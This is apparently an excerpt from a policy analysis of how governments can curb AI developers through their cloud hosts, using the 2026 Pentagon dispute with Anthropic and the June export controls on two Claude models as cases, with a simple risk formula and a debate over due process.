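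The two rulings can both apply for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including the parts that contractors run, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors. Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

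The September ruling could also affect hosts directly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling makes ordinary contract terms risky for any company that supplies the military. Hosts have such terms too. For example, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit under a rule against mass surveillance of civilians. If Microsoft enforced that rule against the Pentagon, the Pentagon might call it a supply-chain risk.

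### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order didn't cover older Claude models.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic also withdrew the models from American users, probably because it had no quick way to tell the two groups apart. An AI company may know which business is paying for an account but not the citizenship of each employee who uses it. Blocking internet traffic from abroad wouldn't have been enough, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

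Anthropic received the order and decided how to comply. AWS revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. The reports don't describe any government order to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so this isn't a case of a government pressing hosts.

A host may nevertheless have helped to cause the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software weaknesses, and media reports said they took this finding to the White House. Some reports said they told Anthropic first. Amazon had a reason not to exaggerate the finding, because it lost a product when Fable left Bedrock. But David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy".

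If these reports are right, a host can influence a release by giving a government a reason to act, without using its control over machines or contracts. Using several clouds might even increase this risk, because each host has staff who test the developer's models.

The government's explanation was incomplete. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weaknesses, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company still hadn't been told the reason. Both reports could be true if officials spoke to reporters but never gave Anthropic a formal explanation.

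The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). They had lasted 18 days.

### Why extra hosts don't reduce this risk

Using several hosts works best when their decisions are independent. Suppose each host has a chance p of dropping the developer in a given year, and the government has a chance g of forcing all of them to stop at once. With n hosts:

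**chance of losing every host = g + (1 − g)pⁿ**

If p is 2% and g is 1%, a developer with one host has about a 3% chance of losing everything. With two hosts, the chance falls to 1.04%, and with four it is almost exactly 1%. Adding more hosts can't bring it below 1%, because the remaining risk comes from the government.

The damage is also greater when all the hosts act together. In the earlier example with 5% spare capacity, Anthropic lost only 39 points of capacity if Google alone withdrew, because Amazon and Microsoft could take over some of the work. If all three withdrew, no host would be left to do so.

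The threat of losing federal contracts is weaker than a legal order, because a host can decide that the developer is worth more to it than the contracts. But the threat could affect every host that sells to the government, and officials may be able to use it without publishing an order that a court could review.

### Foreign hosts and self-owned data centres

A foreign host helps a developer only if it is independent of the government applying the pressure. An AWS data centre in Frankfurt still belongs to Amazon, so moving Claude there wouldn't protect Anthropic from US government pressure on Amazon. A European company with no US military contracts would be harder to threaten, but it would probably still depend on American chips, which the US can restrict.

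| Developer's arrangement | One host withdraws | Government stops all domestic hosts | Government orders the developer to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several domestic hosts | Loses part of its capacity | Loses everything | Must stop everywhere |
| Domestic and independent foreign hosts | Loses part of its capacity | Keeps the foreign part | Must stop everywhere |
| Own data centres | No hosts to lose | Keeps running, unless the order also covers its sites | Must stop everywhere |
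| Published weights | Others can still run the model | Copies abroad keep running | Can't recall the copies |

If a developer had 70% of its capacity at home and 30% with an independent foreign host, its government could cut off the 70% by acting against domestic hosts. The remaining 30% might be enough to serve its most important customers, but probably not to train its next model. The foreign government could also make demands about the capacity in its own country. The developer would then have to satisfy two governments, although neither could cut off all its capacity by acting on hosts alone.

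Using several clouds would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department's order applied to an American developer, which had to obey it wherever its models ran. Owning its data centres would not have helped either. Google and Meta own theirs, so they are safe from a host withdrawing its service, but their government can still order them to stop.

Owning its data centers would have only partly protected a developer from Hegseth's broad ban. Such a company would still have needed chips, electricity, network connections and repairs, and any supplier that also worked for the military would have had to stop dealing with the developer.

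### Should a government have this power?

Supporters argue that decisions about dangerous technology belong to elected governments, not to companies that profit from selling it. If a developer wouldn't or couldn't stop a dangerous model, the government could order the hosts to stop it. The June case suggests that an order to a developer can also work quickly. Unlike the publication of weights, a shutdown can be reversed.

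In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, agreed with Lin that courts should review national security decisions. But it argued that she had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a host should have to stop renting machines to Anthropic for civilian work.

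The Pentagon dispute is also a poor example of a government stopping a dangerous model, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes and Anthropic objected on safety grounds. If Hegseth's pressure had worked, it would have removed restrictions. A government that can stop models through their hosts could therefore also use that power to force a developer to weaken its safeguards.

The June controls are a better test of the argument for stopping dangerous models, but experts disputed the danger. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that called the ability normal for any model built to write secure code. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, told Roytburg that companies use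 these models to find flaws in their own software, so withdrawing them hurts defenders too. He also objected that "there's nothing open and public" about how officials had decided.

Linthicum thought such orders could make OpenAI hesitate before its next release and could push foreign customers towards models from their own countries. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and several other models, so any such effect can't have been very strong.

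The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is much stronger for the February orders than for the June controls. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic with the February orders, but the D.C. Circuit rejected similar claims about the designation it reviewed, so the question isn't settled. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, but a different department imposed them over a specific technical finding and lifted them in less than three weeks.

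The courts may also be too slow to help. Anthropic waited 27 days after Hegseth's post for Lin's first order, and by then some customers had started looking for alternatives. The export controls lasted 18 days. A government could hold back a model during the most valuable weeks of its launch and lift the order before a judge ruled on it.

A fairer procedure already exists for other national security decisions. Lin cited rulings that the US government must normally show even an alleged terrorist organisation the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply before designating it. The government can act first in an emergency, such as when a suspect might move money out of reach. A similar rule for AI would let officials take a model offline immediately if waiting were dangerous, but they would then have to give the developer their reasons and a prompt hearing.
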